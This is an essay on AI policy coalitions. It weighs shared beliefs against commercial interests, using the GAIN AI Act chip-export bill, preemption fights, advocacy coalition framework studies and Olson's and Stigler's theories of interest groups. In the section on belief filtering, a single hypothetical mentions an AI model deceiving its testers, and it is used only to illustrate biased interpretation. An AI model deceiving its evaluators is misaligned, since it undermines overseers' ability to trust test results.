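# Shared beliefs or commercial interests: what holds AI policy coalitions together

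## Two answers to what holds a policy coalition together

A policy coalition is a set of people and organisations who work together to pass, change or stop a law. Many have formed around AI laws in the past few years, and they can be unlikely alliances of companies, campaign groups, researchers and officials who support the same bill for largely unrelated reasons. Political scientists have two main explanations of what holds such allies together. Either they share beliefs about the problem, or they each stand to gain money, market position or influence from the measure.

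Support for one American chip bill makes it hard to choose between shared beliefs and commercial interests as the explanation. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic in backing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill domestic orders for advanced processors before selling to foreign customers. Microsoft had endorsed the bill publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they supported it, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, objected. AI safety advocates already supported the bill. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), sent that September, that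 chip sales to China came at the expense of American buyers and weakened the country's export policy.

So what would keep a cloud company and a safety group on the same side? Amazon and Microsoft are among Nvidia's biggest customers, and a rule that serves domestic buyers first moves them up the queue. The corporate backers also liked a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, as investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) explains, and that would help any firm with data centres abroad. A safety group has no data centres. Nor had the two companies been steady friends of export limits: in February 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025), their leaders had sided with Nvidia against a different set of caps, on exports to countries such as Israel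 and the United Arab Emirates. (One could reply that they wanted the same thing both times, namely chips for their own data centres, wherever those happened to be.)

### What counts as a coalition

The most developed form of the belief explanation is the advocacy coalition framework, or ACF, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. Its basic unit is the policy subsystem, which Weible and Nohrstedt define in *The advocacy coalition framework* as a topic, a territory and the people who actively try to shape what happens there. American AI policy is a subsystem whose members include lobbyists, legislators, civil servants, campaigners, academics and journalists. Subsystems can nest and overlap. California's AI policy is a subsystem within the national one, and chip exports belong to trade and defence policy as much as to AI policy.

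An advocacy coalition consists of actors within a subsystem who share policy core beliefs (discussed below) and also coordinate to a more than trivial degree. Coordination is strong when allies draw up a plan together and carry it out, and weak when they only exchange information or adjust what they do towards a common goal. On this definition, the backers of the GAIN AI Act may not have been a coalition. The bill had a public endorsement from Microsoft, private support from Amazon's cloud unit and a letter from a campaign group, but actors can support the same bill without coordinating. *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions* (Weible, Ingold and colleagues, 2020) adds resources and stability to these attributes, and distinguishes an ideal type of coalition from several subtypes.

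### Three tiers of belief

ACF scholars sort beliefs by how general they are. Deep core beliefs are basic values that people carry into every field. Someone who thinks that government should leave private enterprise alone unless it does proven harm will apply that view to banks and farms as well as AI.

Policy core beliefs concern what matters in one whole field, how serious its problems are and what causes them. One example in AI is the belief that the race towards more capable systems could end in catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* attributes roughly this view to Daniel Kokotajlo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, and contrasts it with the worldview of those who wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

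Secondary beliefs are about particular rules, instruments or budgets, for example whether a developer should have three days or fifteen to report a serious incident. One of the ACF hypotheses listed by Weible and Nohrstedt is that actors will give up secondary beliefs before they admit a weakness in their policy core.

The line between the tiers is hard to draw in practice. In *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025) give the example of nuclear power in climate policy, which is formally a secondary matter because it is one instrument for cutting emissions, but which people in many countries fight over as a question of values. They therefore treat whichever beliefs actually divide a subsystem as its core. By that test, preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, probably belongs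 to the core of American AI policy, even though it appears to settle only which level of government makes the rules. In *The Flood*, Leicht reports that prominent safety groups called preemption a nonstarter and rejected a federal draft that contained it, although the draft also offered what Leicht considered unmistakable safety gains.

### Belief and interest

In its strongest form, the belief answer is that people go into politics to turn their beliefs into policy, "rather than their simple material interests", in the words of a handbook chapter on Sabatier's founding article, *Paul A. Sabatier, "An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change"*. Nobody has time to check every claim about a complicated problem, so everybody filters new information through what they already think. Two actors with the same filter will read an event the same way, so they need little bargaining before they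 can act together, and they will still agree when the next bill comes along. Weible and Nohrstedt state the resulting prediction that where policy core beliefs are in dispute, the line-up of allies and opponents should stay fairly stable for a decade or so. Satoh and colleagues describe shared beliefs as the glue of coalitions, and studies in many fields have found that like-minded actors tend to coordinate.

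According to the interest answer, a company has owners, revenue and rivals, so it can compare what it would earn under a measure with what it would earn under the likely alternative. It will support the measure for as long as the difference exceeds the cost of lobbying. Executives may sincerely believe their testimony, but the alliance will still end when the gain no longer covers that cost. Some of the ACF's evidence also fits this account, because firms in the same market position face the same threats and hire the same sort of advisers, and so could easily come to think alike. The shared belief would then be real, but it would not be what holds the alliance together.

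The two accounts give different predictions about who stays in a coalition when a bill changes. Suppose Congress had amended the GAIN AI Act so that it still blocked sales to China but no longer gave American buyers priority. A safety group worried about Chinese access to advanced chips would still have had good reason to stay, but a cloud company that joined to get chips would have lost its main reason for supporting the bill.

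Most scholars hold a softer version of one of the two answers. The ACF's founders never denied that self-interest exists. In *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, Pechmann and Hinkel (2026) argue that researchers who apply the framework mostly study beliefs about the good of society and neglect other beliefs. They distinguish purposive beliefs, which concern long-term benefits to society, from material beliefs, which concern short-term benefits to the actor or its group. Material actors are those motivated mainly by material beliefs. Material benefits include political influence as well as money, so a campaign group that wants access to ministers has material beliefs too. According to a teaching page from IPPA, an association of public policy scholars, research has not settled whether allies must share core beliefs or whether secondary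 ones are enough, and some scholars also give weight to common interests, trust and resources.

An alliance whose members back the same measure without sharing policy core beliefs is a coalition of convenience. Satoh and colleagues expect such alliances to be short-lived. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025), an American grant-maker, likewise describes them as pragmatic partnerships that disband once they achieve their goals, but it notes that some become more cohesive and turn into lasting coalitions. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends something similar for AI policy, "incompletely theorized agreements", in which groups agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Candidates include norms for AI research and the regulation of military AI. The paper argues that such agreements are possible and useful, but this does not establish how long they would last.

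### Frontier AI bills and preemption

Much of the disagreement has been over frontier AI bills, which require developers of the most capable models to take steps such as writing safety plans, reporting incidents or submitting to audits. The best-known example, California's SB 1047, never became law. According to Tech Policy Press, it would have required safety plans and independent audits of large developers and made them liable for harms.

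Federal preemption is the main threat to state bills of this kind. A proposal in President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" of 2025 would have kept states from regulating AI for ten years. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. Mitchell (2026) describes the lobbying that followed between child-safety campaigners and accelerationists, who want as few restrictions as possible. Later drafts paired preemption with federal duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes one that two House members from opposite parties released in June 2026. It would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported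 the same day that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state laws.

When allies endorse a package like this, it is hard to tell from the endorsement alone which part they wanted. Some may want the override and tolerate the duties, while others may want the reverse.

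### Who has what at stake

A frontier AI bill would directly affect model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to write the required plans and pay the auditors. The burden is uneven because a large developer may already do much of what a bill requires, while a smaller rival would have to start from nothing. Developers also have a stake in chip policy because they need enormous amounts of computing power.

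Cloud providers rent that computing power out, so they want plenty of chips and the freedom to install them where the customers are. Microsoft, for instance, was developing data centres in the United Arab Emirates with the firm G42 when it lobbied against the caps of early 2025. Chipmakers have a simpler stake, because they lose revenue when a market is closed to them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the time that the company's revenue in China was half what it had been before the restrictions. Export limits have continued to change since then. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and imposed licence requirements for five more countries.

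Investors care about the value of everything they own, which may include dozens of young companies that no frontier AI bill covers yet but a later one might. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a $100 million super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to campaign against strict AI safeguards. The Daily Signal found the super PAC running advertisements in Texas and New York, which had both passed AI laws.

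Safety groups' main stake is the goal itself, as they sell nothing that these laws would tax or ban. They also depend on donors, access and a reputation for sincerity, and protecting that reputation may limit the deals they can make. One ACF hypothesis is that leaders of purposive groups are more constrained in the positions they can express than leaders of material groups. Pechmann and Hinkel found a more balanced pattern in their German case, where both types of actor could be constrained in expressing beliefs of their own type and were more flexible in expressing beliefs of the other type.

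A single firm can hold several of these stakes at once. Amazon rents out computing power, buys chips from Nvidia and designs processors to compete with them, and Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* names Microsoft and Google as chip designers too. Amazon would have gained from the GAIN AI Act as a buyer of scarce chips, and probably as a rival of Nvidia, but it could have lost as an operator of data centres abroad unless the exemption for trusted entities covered it. Google, which also develops frontier models, took no position on the bill. Its interests may have cancelled out, or it may have seen no benefit in quarrelling with a supplier. A company therefore often has both something to gain and something to lose from a bill, and a change to one clause can alter the balance.

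### Joining, staying and winning

Discussions of coalitions often fail to separate the questions of why actors join, why they stay, and whether the alliance achieves anything, even though the answer to one can be a poor guide to the others.

A reason for joining a coalition needs to apply only at the time of joining. Amazon's need for chips easily explains its support in November 2025, but does not settle how Amazon would respond to the next export bill or what it would do if chips became plentiful.

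It takes years to observe whether a coalition stays together. Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) scholars recommend following a policy subsystem for at least a decade, and American AI policy has barely existed that long. *How New Issues Become Polarized* traces an early period, from 2017 to 2022, when the two parties could still cooperate on AI, before lobbying became more coordinated and easy agreements gave way to disputes over stronger rules. A conference paper, *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US*, already finds two competing coalitions under President Biden, one favouring minimal regulation and the other stricter controls.

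But AI policy still has some of the features by which Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, identify a new subsystem: the issue is new, few or no policies are in place, and it is unclear which level of government should act. The preemption fight is over that last point. Ingold and colleagues expect beliefs in new subsystems to be fluid and coordination to follow no clear pattern of belief, and earlier work on such subsystems led researchers to expect coalitions of convenience. If that is right, a mixed alliance behind an AI bill in 2025 is weak evidence against the ACF, because the ACF's own adherents would expect one at this stage. The harder test comes later, when the actors have had time to work out what they think.

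A coalition can succeed without lasting, since a coalition of convenience that dissolves after winning its law has done its job. Self-interest does not reliably help or hinder success. Around 1.6 million tonnes of Second World War munitions lie in German waters, and Pechmann and Hinkel used interviews and documents to study the policy on them from 2000 to 2021. At first, the pursuit of money and influence helped to keep things as they were, and the authorities removed munitions only when the danger was immediate. Later, the same kinds of interest aligned with environmental goals, and material and purposive actors campaigned together for systematic clearance.

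## How shared beliefs bind allies

The ACF explains the bond between allies as a chain of causes. Allies filter evidence in the same way, which leads them to trust each other, and trust makes it easier to act together. They also overestimate how strong and malicious their opponents are, which makes the alliance seem more necessary. Any of these links can fail, but most statistical tests examine only whether organisations that agree also work together, not the steps in between.

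### From belief to joint action

Changing people's minds is very hard in fields that are both technically complicated and ideologically divisive. *Social Networks and the Challenge of Learning for Sustainability* takes a possible explanation from the ACF, which is that beliefs, bias and social networks affect one another. If an AI developer announces that one of its models deceived its testers, someone who expects a catastrophe will take this as a warning, while someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated may take it as proof that testing works. Both will then discuss the news mostly with colleagues who read it the same way. Coalitions also use technical information to argue with opponents and mobilise supporters, among other things (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012).

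Coalitions still accept some evidence that challenges their beliefs. The ACF's founders expected opponents to learn more from each other where they had accepted data and theory to work with, and where a prestigious professional forum brought together experts from both sides. Climate science may be an example. Karimo, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration*, surveyed climate policy organisations in 11 countries, excluding the United States, and found that hardly any disputed that the climate is changing or that human activity is an important cause. The same organisations disagreed about nuclear power and about which countries should lead. Once nearly every organisation in a field accepts a belief, that belief can no longer explain which of them become allies.

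There is stronger evidence that disagreement leads to distrust than that agreement leads to trust. Karimo and colleagues cite research in which environmental organisations with different goals distrusted each other, but it doesn't follow that organisations with the same goals will trust each other. A safety group could agree with all of an AI developer's testimony about catastrophic risk and still suspect that the developer wants a rule its competitors can't afford. Karimo and colleagues also describe a study of American fracking policy in which Lee and Dodge found that most organisations kept talking to actors they distrusted, whether to monitor, persuade or discourage them. A few public agencies and legal organisations even collaborated with such actors to remain neutral.

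Trust makes it easier for allies to work together. They can share a draft amendment without fearing a leak and divide up the lobbying without writing a contract. But somebody still has to pay the lobbyists, and a group that trusts its allies completely may leave all the work to them.

Sabatier called the last link the devil shift, a tendency to overestimate both the bad intentions and the capacities of one's opponents. It should strengthen an alliance by making disputes with allies look petty and compromise with the enemy look dangerous. To show that a fear is an overestimate, a researcher needs a benchmark, such as how people outside both camps rate the same opponent, because some fears have a factual basis. A safety campaigner who thinks the other side is rich, for example, can point to a $100 million super PAC. The devil shift could also weaken an alliance, since a small group that thinks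 its opponents are unbeatable may decide to save its money. And it may fade with contact between opponents. Kammerer and Ingold (2025) observe in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination* that policymaking takes years and often forces people to deal with the other side.

### Stable camps and agreement on essentials

Two of the ACF's hypotheses follow from this chain. The first, the stability hypothesis, is that line-ups will last for a decade or so. It applies only to major controversies over core beliefs. The second is that allies will largely agree on the policy core but less on secondary matters. For example, two safety groups might both believe that AI companies cannot regulate themselves, while one wants the government to license developers and the other wants courts to make them pay for harm.

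An early study of American offshore oil leasing fits the stability hypothesis well. Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair followed the dispute from 1969 to 1986 and found two stable and completely opposed camps, one of environmental groups and one of oil companies. The federal agencies stood between them and shifted toward one side or the other. These shifts coincided with outside events such as the oil crises and the election of President Carter. Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier, the framework's founders, reviewed six case studies in *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (1994), on subjects from Canadian education to American telecommunications. They judged the studies generally supportive but saw a need for several revisions to the framework.

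Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, catalogued 161 applications of the ACF published between 2007 and 2014, on top of 80 covered by an earlier review. Drawing on that catalogue and a later review, Ingold and colleagues report that many applications confirmed that allies agree more on policy core beliefs than on secondary ones. They also name exceptions, including studies that found more agreement on secondary beliefs and one in which the cohesion of a coalition's beliefs changed over time. According to Satoh and colleagues, the later review counted the tendency of people with similar beliefs to coordinate among the best-established findings of ACF research.

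Such verdicts probably deserve less weight than the number of studies suggests. Most applications are qualitative case studies of a single field, and researchers have drawn the line between core and secondary beliefs in different places. One team counted beliefs about the seriousness of a region's problems as secondary, while another used beliefs of that kind to measure the policy core. With so much freedom, researchers can easily find that allies agree on the core. Keith Dowding is harsher in a chapter also titled *The advocacy coalition framework*. He considers most of the hypotheses relatively trivial and thinks that, even so, they have received little empirical confirmation.

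*Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States* gives clearer support, because it examined which beliefs separated the camps in the press debate. It analysed 1,410 statements in three national newspapers and found that organisations fell into three coalitions according to whether they thought humans were changing the climate, whether they put ecology before the economy and whether they wanted government regulation. Their views on particular policies, such as cap and trade, did not divide them in this way. The ACF would predict this, although statements to newspapers show what organisations say in public, not whom they work with.

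Camps can also stay stable while many of the partnerships within them change. Kammerer and Ingold compared surveys of Swiss climate policy from 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2021–22. Of all the partnerships in either of the first two surveys, only about a tenth appeared in both. For the second and third surveys, 36 percent did. Some of this turnover must be due to different organisations answering each time. But an organisation that counts on a particular ally for ten years would be taking a considerable risk, at least in Switzerland.

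### Why agreement may not be enough

Schlager (1995), in *Policy making and collective action*, pointed out that the ACF did not explain how people who agree come to act together, an objection its supporters have been working on ever since. A law requiring audits of AI models would please every group that wants one, including groups that did nothing to get it passed. Lobbying is expensive, so each group would do best if its allies paid for it. If they all reason this way, nobody lobbies, even if they all sincerely share the goal.

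Sabatier's definition of a coalition includes both shared beliefs and coordination, but Schlager noticed that researchers spent nearly all their effort on the beliefs. Her example was the oil leasing study, which counted two camps as coalitions because their members expressed similar views, and did not trace any change in policy to coordinated action by either camp. She also argued that stable beliefs did not imply stable coalitions.

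To remedy this, she added a theory of collective action to the ACF, drawing much of it from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who had studied how people organise themselves to manage shared resources. In Ostrom's account, people are likely to form a coalition if most of them think they will be harmed without a new rule and if the rule would affect them in similar ways. They are more likely to do so if they are few, expect to keep dealing with each other, and can get information and enforce agreements without much effort or expense. To keep the coalition going, they must share burdens and benefits fairly, watch for members who break their promises, and punish them.

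Two of these conditions seem hard to meet in alliances between AI companies and campaign groups. A frontier AI bill would affect them differently, because only the companies would have to comply with it. It is also hard to see how a coalition would punish a large company, beyond complaining to the press, for quietly lobbying to weaken a clause the company had publicly endorsed.

According to Satoh and colleagues, Schlager's criticism of the ACF led many researchers to test whether actors with similar beliefs do in fact coordinate. The causal chain also suggests a theoretical reply. Trust makes cooperation easier, and the devil shift makes staying out seem riskier. Coordination can also be weak. A group that only monitors its allies and avoids contradicting them expends almost no effort, so it has little reason to leave the work to others.

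This reply is partly right, but it doesn't explain why many people who agree still don't work together. Ingold and colleagues surveyed organisations involved in three new fields of Swiss policy and grouped them by belief. In the dispute over fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, the larger group of actors with similar policy core beliefs had only 34 percent of the possible working relationships among its members. No organisation can work closely with all the others, but most like-minded pairs in that group did not coordinate strongly, so something other than shared belief must distinguish them from the pairs that did.

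### How researchers measure belief homophily

Belief homophily is the tendency of actors to work with others who hold similar beliefs. To test for it, researchers need to record beliefs and working relationships separately. They list the organisations that matter in a field, show each one the list and ask which of the others it works with. Karimo and colleagues, for instance, asked about long-term, mutual collaboration on climate policy. The same organisations then rate their agreement with a series of statements, usually from 1 to 5. The researchers use these ratings to calculate how similar each pair's beliefs are.

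The question about working relationships has to be reasonably strict. In 1998 Zafonte and Sabatier suggested that two actors who support each other's positions have a weak tie. If a researcher counted every such tie as coordination, agreement would be a form of coordination, so finding the two together would be unsurprising. Kammerer and Ingold would require at least that the actors had a chance to interact, or knew each other's position before stating their own.

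An ordinary regression is not quite suitable for such data, because relationships depend on each other. If A works with B and B works with C, then A and C will probably meet and may start to work together whatever they believe. Many researchers therefore use an exponential random graph model, or ERGM, which treats the whole network as the thing to explain. For any two organisations it estimates

log-odds of a tie = baseline + β × belief similarity + other terms,

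given all the other ties in the network. The other terms cover such things as whether one organisation thinks the other influential, whether ties tend to be mutual, and whether the two have partners in common. The homophily coefficient is β. If it is zero, agreement makes no difference. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, then going from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplies the odds of a tie by e to the power of β.

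Suppose a survey has two statements, that one's country should lead in cutting emissions and that renewable energy is too costly. An environmental group answers 5 and 1, a research institute 5 and 2, and a steelmaker 1 and 5. The straight-line distance from the institute's answers is 1 to the environmental group's and 5 to the steelmaker's, while the group and the steelmaker are about 5.7 apart. If identical answers score 1 and answers at the largest distance score 0, the institute's similarity is 0.82 with the environmental group and 0.12 with the steelmaker, a difference of about 0.7.

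For Finland, Karimo and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.97 on the most disputed beliefs. Multiplied by 0.7 this gives 0.68, and e to the power of 0.68 is about 2, so the institute's odds of working with the environmental group are twice its odds of working with the steelmaker, other things being equal. If it had a 10 percent chance of working with the steelmaker, its chance of working with the environmental group would be 18 percent. With the Japanese coefficient, 2.71, it would be 43 percent. Both estimates are statistically significant, but the Finnish effect is much smaller, and like-minded organisations there would still usually not be partners.

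### What the tests have found

Earlier tests mostly supported homophily. Satoh and colleagues recount that Weible found in 2005 that coordination clustered by shared belief, and that Matti and Sandström found in 2011 that actors formed coalitions with those who shared their beliefs. Findings differed more on which beliefs mattered. Leifeld's 2013 study of German pensions found that actors came together over policy instruments, such as more immigration or more jobs for women, which the ACF would ordinarily call secondary. Ingold had found in 2011 that both core and instrument beliefs mattered in Swiss climate policy.

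Karimo and colleagues tried to settle the matter using surveys that about 750 organisations had answered between 2010 and 2016. They sorted the survey statements into general beliefs about climate policy, which correspond roughly to the policy core, and beliefs about instruments. For each country, they then picked the ten statements from either set that drew the most varied answers. They reasoned that organisations look for allies when they can see that others oppose them, so the beliefs in dispute should matter most, whatever tier they belong to.

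All three kinds of similarity predicted collaboration in most countries. Agreement on disputed beliefs predicted it in all eleven countries except Taiwan, agreement on general beliefs in all except Portugal, and agreement on instruments in eight. Disputed beliefs had the largest coefficient in five countries: Brazil, the Czech Republic, Finland, Japan and South Korea. Their coefficients ranged from 0.40 in Taiwan to 2.71 in Japan. The response rate in Australia was only 45 percent, and many of its most influential organisations did not reply, but the overall pattern was much the same when the researchers left Australia out.

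This is good evidence for homophily in general, and somewhat weaker evidence that disputed beliefs are special. The disputed statements came from the other two sets, so the three measures overlap. The result is also statistically unsurprising, because a belief that everyone holds cannot distinguish partners from non-partners, even if nobody would work with an organisation that rejected it. Perhaps no Finnish environmental group would collaborate with a body that denied climate change, but a survey in which hardly anyone denies it could not show this.

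Two organisations may also end up on the same side because they are avoiding everyone else. Karimo and colleagues cite research suggesting that disagreement may deter organisations more than agreement attracts them, and that even a slight tendency to avoid those who are different can produce a heavily segregated network. In a survey, this would look like homophily. But allies who came together for lack of alternatives might leave sooner if one appeared.

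Homophily also depends on the setting. Several studies found it mainly in fields with a lot of conflict. Satoh and colleagues compared climate policy in nine countries and found that homophily was stronger where institutions were more majoritarian, meaning that a bare majority could more easily govern alone. Where institutions required broad agreement, actors cooperated more widely. The United States is an odd case because its federal structure divides power more than a purely majoritarian system would. Weible and Henry, in *Advocacy Coalitions*, think that the classic like-minded coalition is most typical of advanced democracies with intense, lasting conflicts over established issues. There is now intense conflict over American AI policy, but it is hardly an established issue.

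In the new Swiss policy fields that Ingold and colleagues studied, shared beliefs were a poor predictor of who worked together. On food waste, a group of 15 mainly business and liberal organisations with similar policy core beliefs had 17 percent of the possible ties among themselves, but 25 percent of the possible ties to organisations in the other group. On antimicrobial resistance, five organisations with similar views on instruments, including the farmers' association, had 35 percent of the possible ties with each other, compared with 14 percent within the smaller of the groups defined by core beliefs. These percentages come from small groups and do not control for other factors, but they are a reason for caution about inferring organisations' beliefs from their membership of a new alliance.

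### Power, trust and resources

Organisations also have reasons to work with powerful partners. Resource dependence theory, which comes from the study of organisations, predicts that they will seek out such partners for the resources they hold. In all 11 countries that Karimo and colleagues studied, organisations were more likely to collaborate with those they themselves considered influential. A general reputation for influence, measured by how many others named the organisation, mattered in only five.

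Other studies found less evidence that organisations seek out powerful partners. Kammerer and Ingold found no significant tendency to coordinate with influential actors in Swiss climate policy, and they note that Matti and Sandström had similar results. Henry's *Ideology, power, and the structure of policy networks* (2011) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. He found that the pursuit of power did not shape the network as a whole but might shape it among actors who were already ideologically similar. Organisations would then consider only partners with similar beliefs, and take influence into account when choosing which of them to approach. Satoh and colleagues found that actors in majoritarian countries tended to coordinate with both like-minded and influential actors, and that the attraction of influence could weaken the preference for like-minded partners, though only up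 to a point.

Trust is harder to assess, because these surveys mostly infer it from the shape of the network. Karimo and colleagues found that collaboration tended to be mutual in nine of eleven countries, and that two organisations with a common partner were more likely to collaborate with each other in all eleven. Both patterns could arise because organisations trust their partners and their partners' partners, or simply because they keep meeting at the same hearings. Henry, Lubell and McCoy, in *Belief systems and social capital as drivers of policy network structure* (2011), surveyed people involved in land-use and transport planning in four regions of California. They concluded that brokers who introduced their contacts to one another held coalitions of like-minded actors together. If so, a coalition could lose much of its coordination when one well-connected person changes jobs, even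 if everyone's beliefs stay the same.

The models can show that belief similarity still predicts collaboration after accounting for perceived influence and the structure of the network. The sizes of the coefficients are not a sound basis for ranking these causes, because the variables are measured on different scales. Belief similarity may run from 0 to 1 across dozens of statements, while perceived influence is a yes or a no.

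These studies provide much less evidence about money, since none of them measures whether two organisations would profit from the same law. The closest measure is Kammerer and Ingold's control for whether two actors were of the same type, such as business, energy or civil society. Actors of the same type were more likely to share beliefs, but not significantly more likely to coordinate once the model took beliefs into account. This is weak evidence against the view that belief is merely a stand-in for interest. But the control is rough and would put Nvidia and Amazon in the same category.

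### Do allies come to think alike?

Allies who agree may have chosen each other because they agreed, or they may have come to agree by working together. Henry, Dietz and Sweeney describe both routes in *Coevolution of Networks and Beliefs in U.S. Environmental Risk Policy*. Researchers cannot distinguish the two with a single survey, and Karimo and colleagues had only one for each country. The difference matters for coalitions of convenience because, if working together changes beliefs, companies and campaign groups that joined forces for unrelated reasons might in time come to share an outlook.

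Kammerer and Ingold call this a "chicken and egg" problem, and they could examine both directions at once with their Swiss data. They took working relationships from the three surveys, and beliefs from the written positions that organisations submitted in official consultations on climate laws in 2004, 2009 and 2022. They coded each submission on seven policy core beliefs, such as the seriousness of the problem and the proper role of the state, and on four to eight secondary matters, such as a carbon levy on fuel. They counted two organisations as like-minded if the pair was among the most similar quarter of pairs at that date. The surveys covered 79 actors, but the analysis excluded government agencies because they do not take part in consultations.

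The researchers' statistical model simulates the time between surveys as a series of small steps. At each step, an actor may make or drop a tie. The model estimates the tendencies that best reproduce the networks the researchers later observed. In the model, coordination and agreement can each influence the other over time.

Agreement led to coordination, with a coefficient of 1.13 and a standard error of 0.37, but policy core beliefs had no special role. When Kammerer and Ingold ran the model on each tier of beliefs separately, the coefficient was 1.18 for policy core beliefs and 1.38 for secondary ones. This contradicts the Advocacy Coalition Framework's view that policy core beliefs are the main tie between allies, even though the field was mature and the data were suited to detecting such an effect.

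Surprisingly, the researchers found no evidence that working together made two partners' beliefs more alike. The estimate was slightly negative and far from significant, and they dropped it from their final model because it made the model unstable. They did find an indirect effect. If A worked with B, and B agreed with C, then A was more likely to come to agree with C (coefficient 0.24, standard error 0.07).

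Kammerer and Ingold conclude that coordination and shared belief reinforce each other, and suggest that years of negotiating over secondary matters may bring actors closer on the policy core. That is possible, but the indirect effect is an odd basis for it, because actors ended up closer to their partners' other allies but no closer to the partners themselves, from whom they would presumably learn. One reason may be that the partners already agreed and had little room to converge. Another may be that organisations write the consultation documents for officials to read and, as Kammerer and Ingold acknowledge, may frame their positions strategically. Allies might also consult each other or copy from a common template before they submit, in which case some of the apparent convergence of beliefs would be a product of coordination.

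So the Swiss results are better evidence that actors choose like-minded partners than that partners change each other's beliefs. Any such change is also likely to be slow. The gaps between the surveys were about six and eleven years, longer than Congress has seriously debated frontier AI.

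## How commercial interests bind allies

If commercial interests hold a coalition together, a company stays for as long as membership is profitable, and economists have studied since the 1960s when it is. They began with the problem that allies may leave the lobbying to each other, which Schlager later raised against the ACF.

### Why small industries organise

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people in a large group will not work for their common interest unless somebody forces them to or rewards them individually for it. His dictionary article, *Collective Action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff, whether or not they had paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it.

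Small groups can fund lobbying more easily. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs 15 and would bring an industry 100. If the industry has two equal firms, each would gain 50, so either would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. If there are ten equal firms, each would gain only 10, and none would pay alone. The ten could still agree to split the bill, but a million consumers could not. When firms are unequal, the largest will often pay for lobbying that benefits everyone, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. He cited figures showing that 153 of 421 American trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members, and that about 5 percent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers contributed half its money.

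Frontier AI is a small industry in Olson's sense. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only a few firms build the most capable systems, so a developer that lobbies on a frontier AI bill can expect to receive much of the benefit itself. Olson didn't think this advantage extended to business as a whole, which has the usual problems of large groups. American industries had won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general had failed to stop progressive taxation. His theory gives more reason to expect a handful of AI firms to lobby over one clause than all companies to take the same side on AI.

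Large groups can survive if they give their members something that outsiders cannot have. The American Medical Association, for example, published journals that doctors needed and helped defend them against malpractice suits, and Olson considered its political power a by-product of these services. A member of such a group might well stay for the services while disliking its lobbying, so membership is poor evidence of which policies a member wants.

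Olson acknowledged that his theory could not explain why committed people keep working for a cause they know is lost, and that it offered little insight into charities or religious groups. He could have counted the satisfaction of doing good as a private benefit, but he saw that the theory would then fit any behaviour and nobody could refute it. In an alliance between an AI developer and a safety group, his theory therefore explains the developer's behaviour much better than the safety group's.

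### Regulation that an industry wants

Olson explained which groups could organise, and George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what they would want from the government. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry might seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products or help in fixing prices.

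Stigler thought limits on competition were usually worth more to an industry than money. American quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. He thought refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, rail journeys were longer and roads were better. These three factors accounted for about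 half of the variation between states. This is fairly good evidence for his theory, though a regulator who cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. His tests on occupational licensing gave weaker results, and fewer than half of the coefficients were statistically significant.

The theory has more trouble explaining why regulation begins. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's ideas, pointed out in an essay for the collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) that industries often, and perhaps usually, resist new regulation. They fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. An industry turns to influencing a regulator's decisions only after the regulator has been set up.

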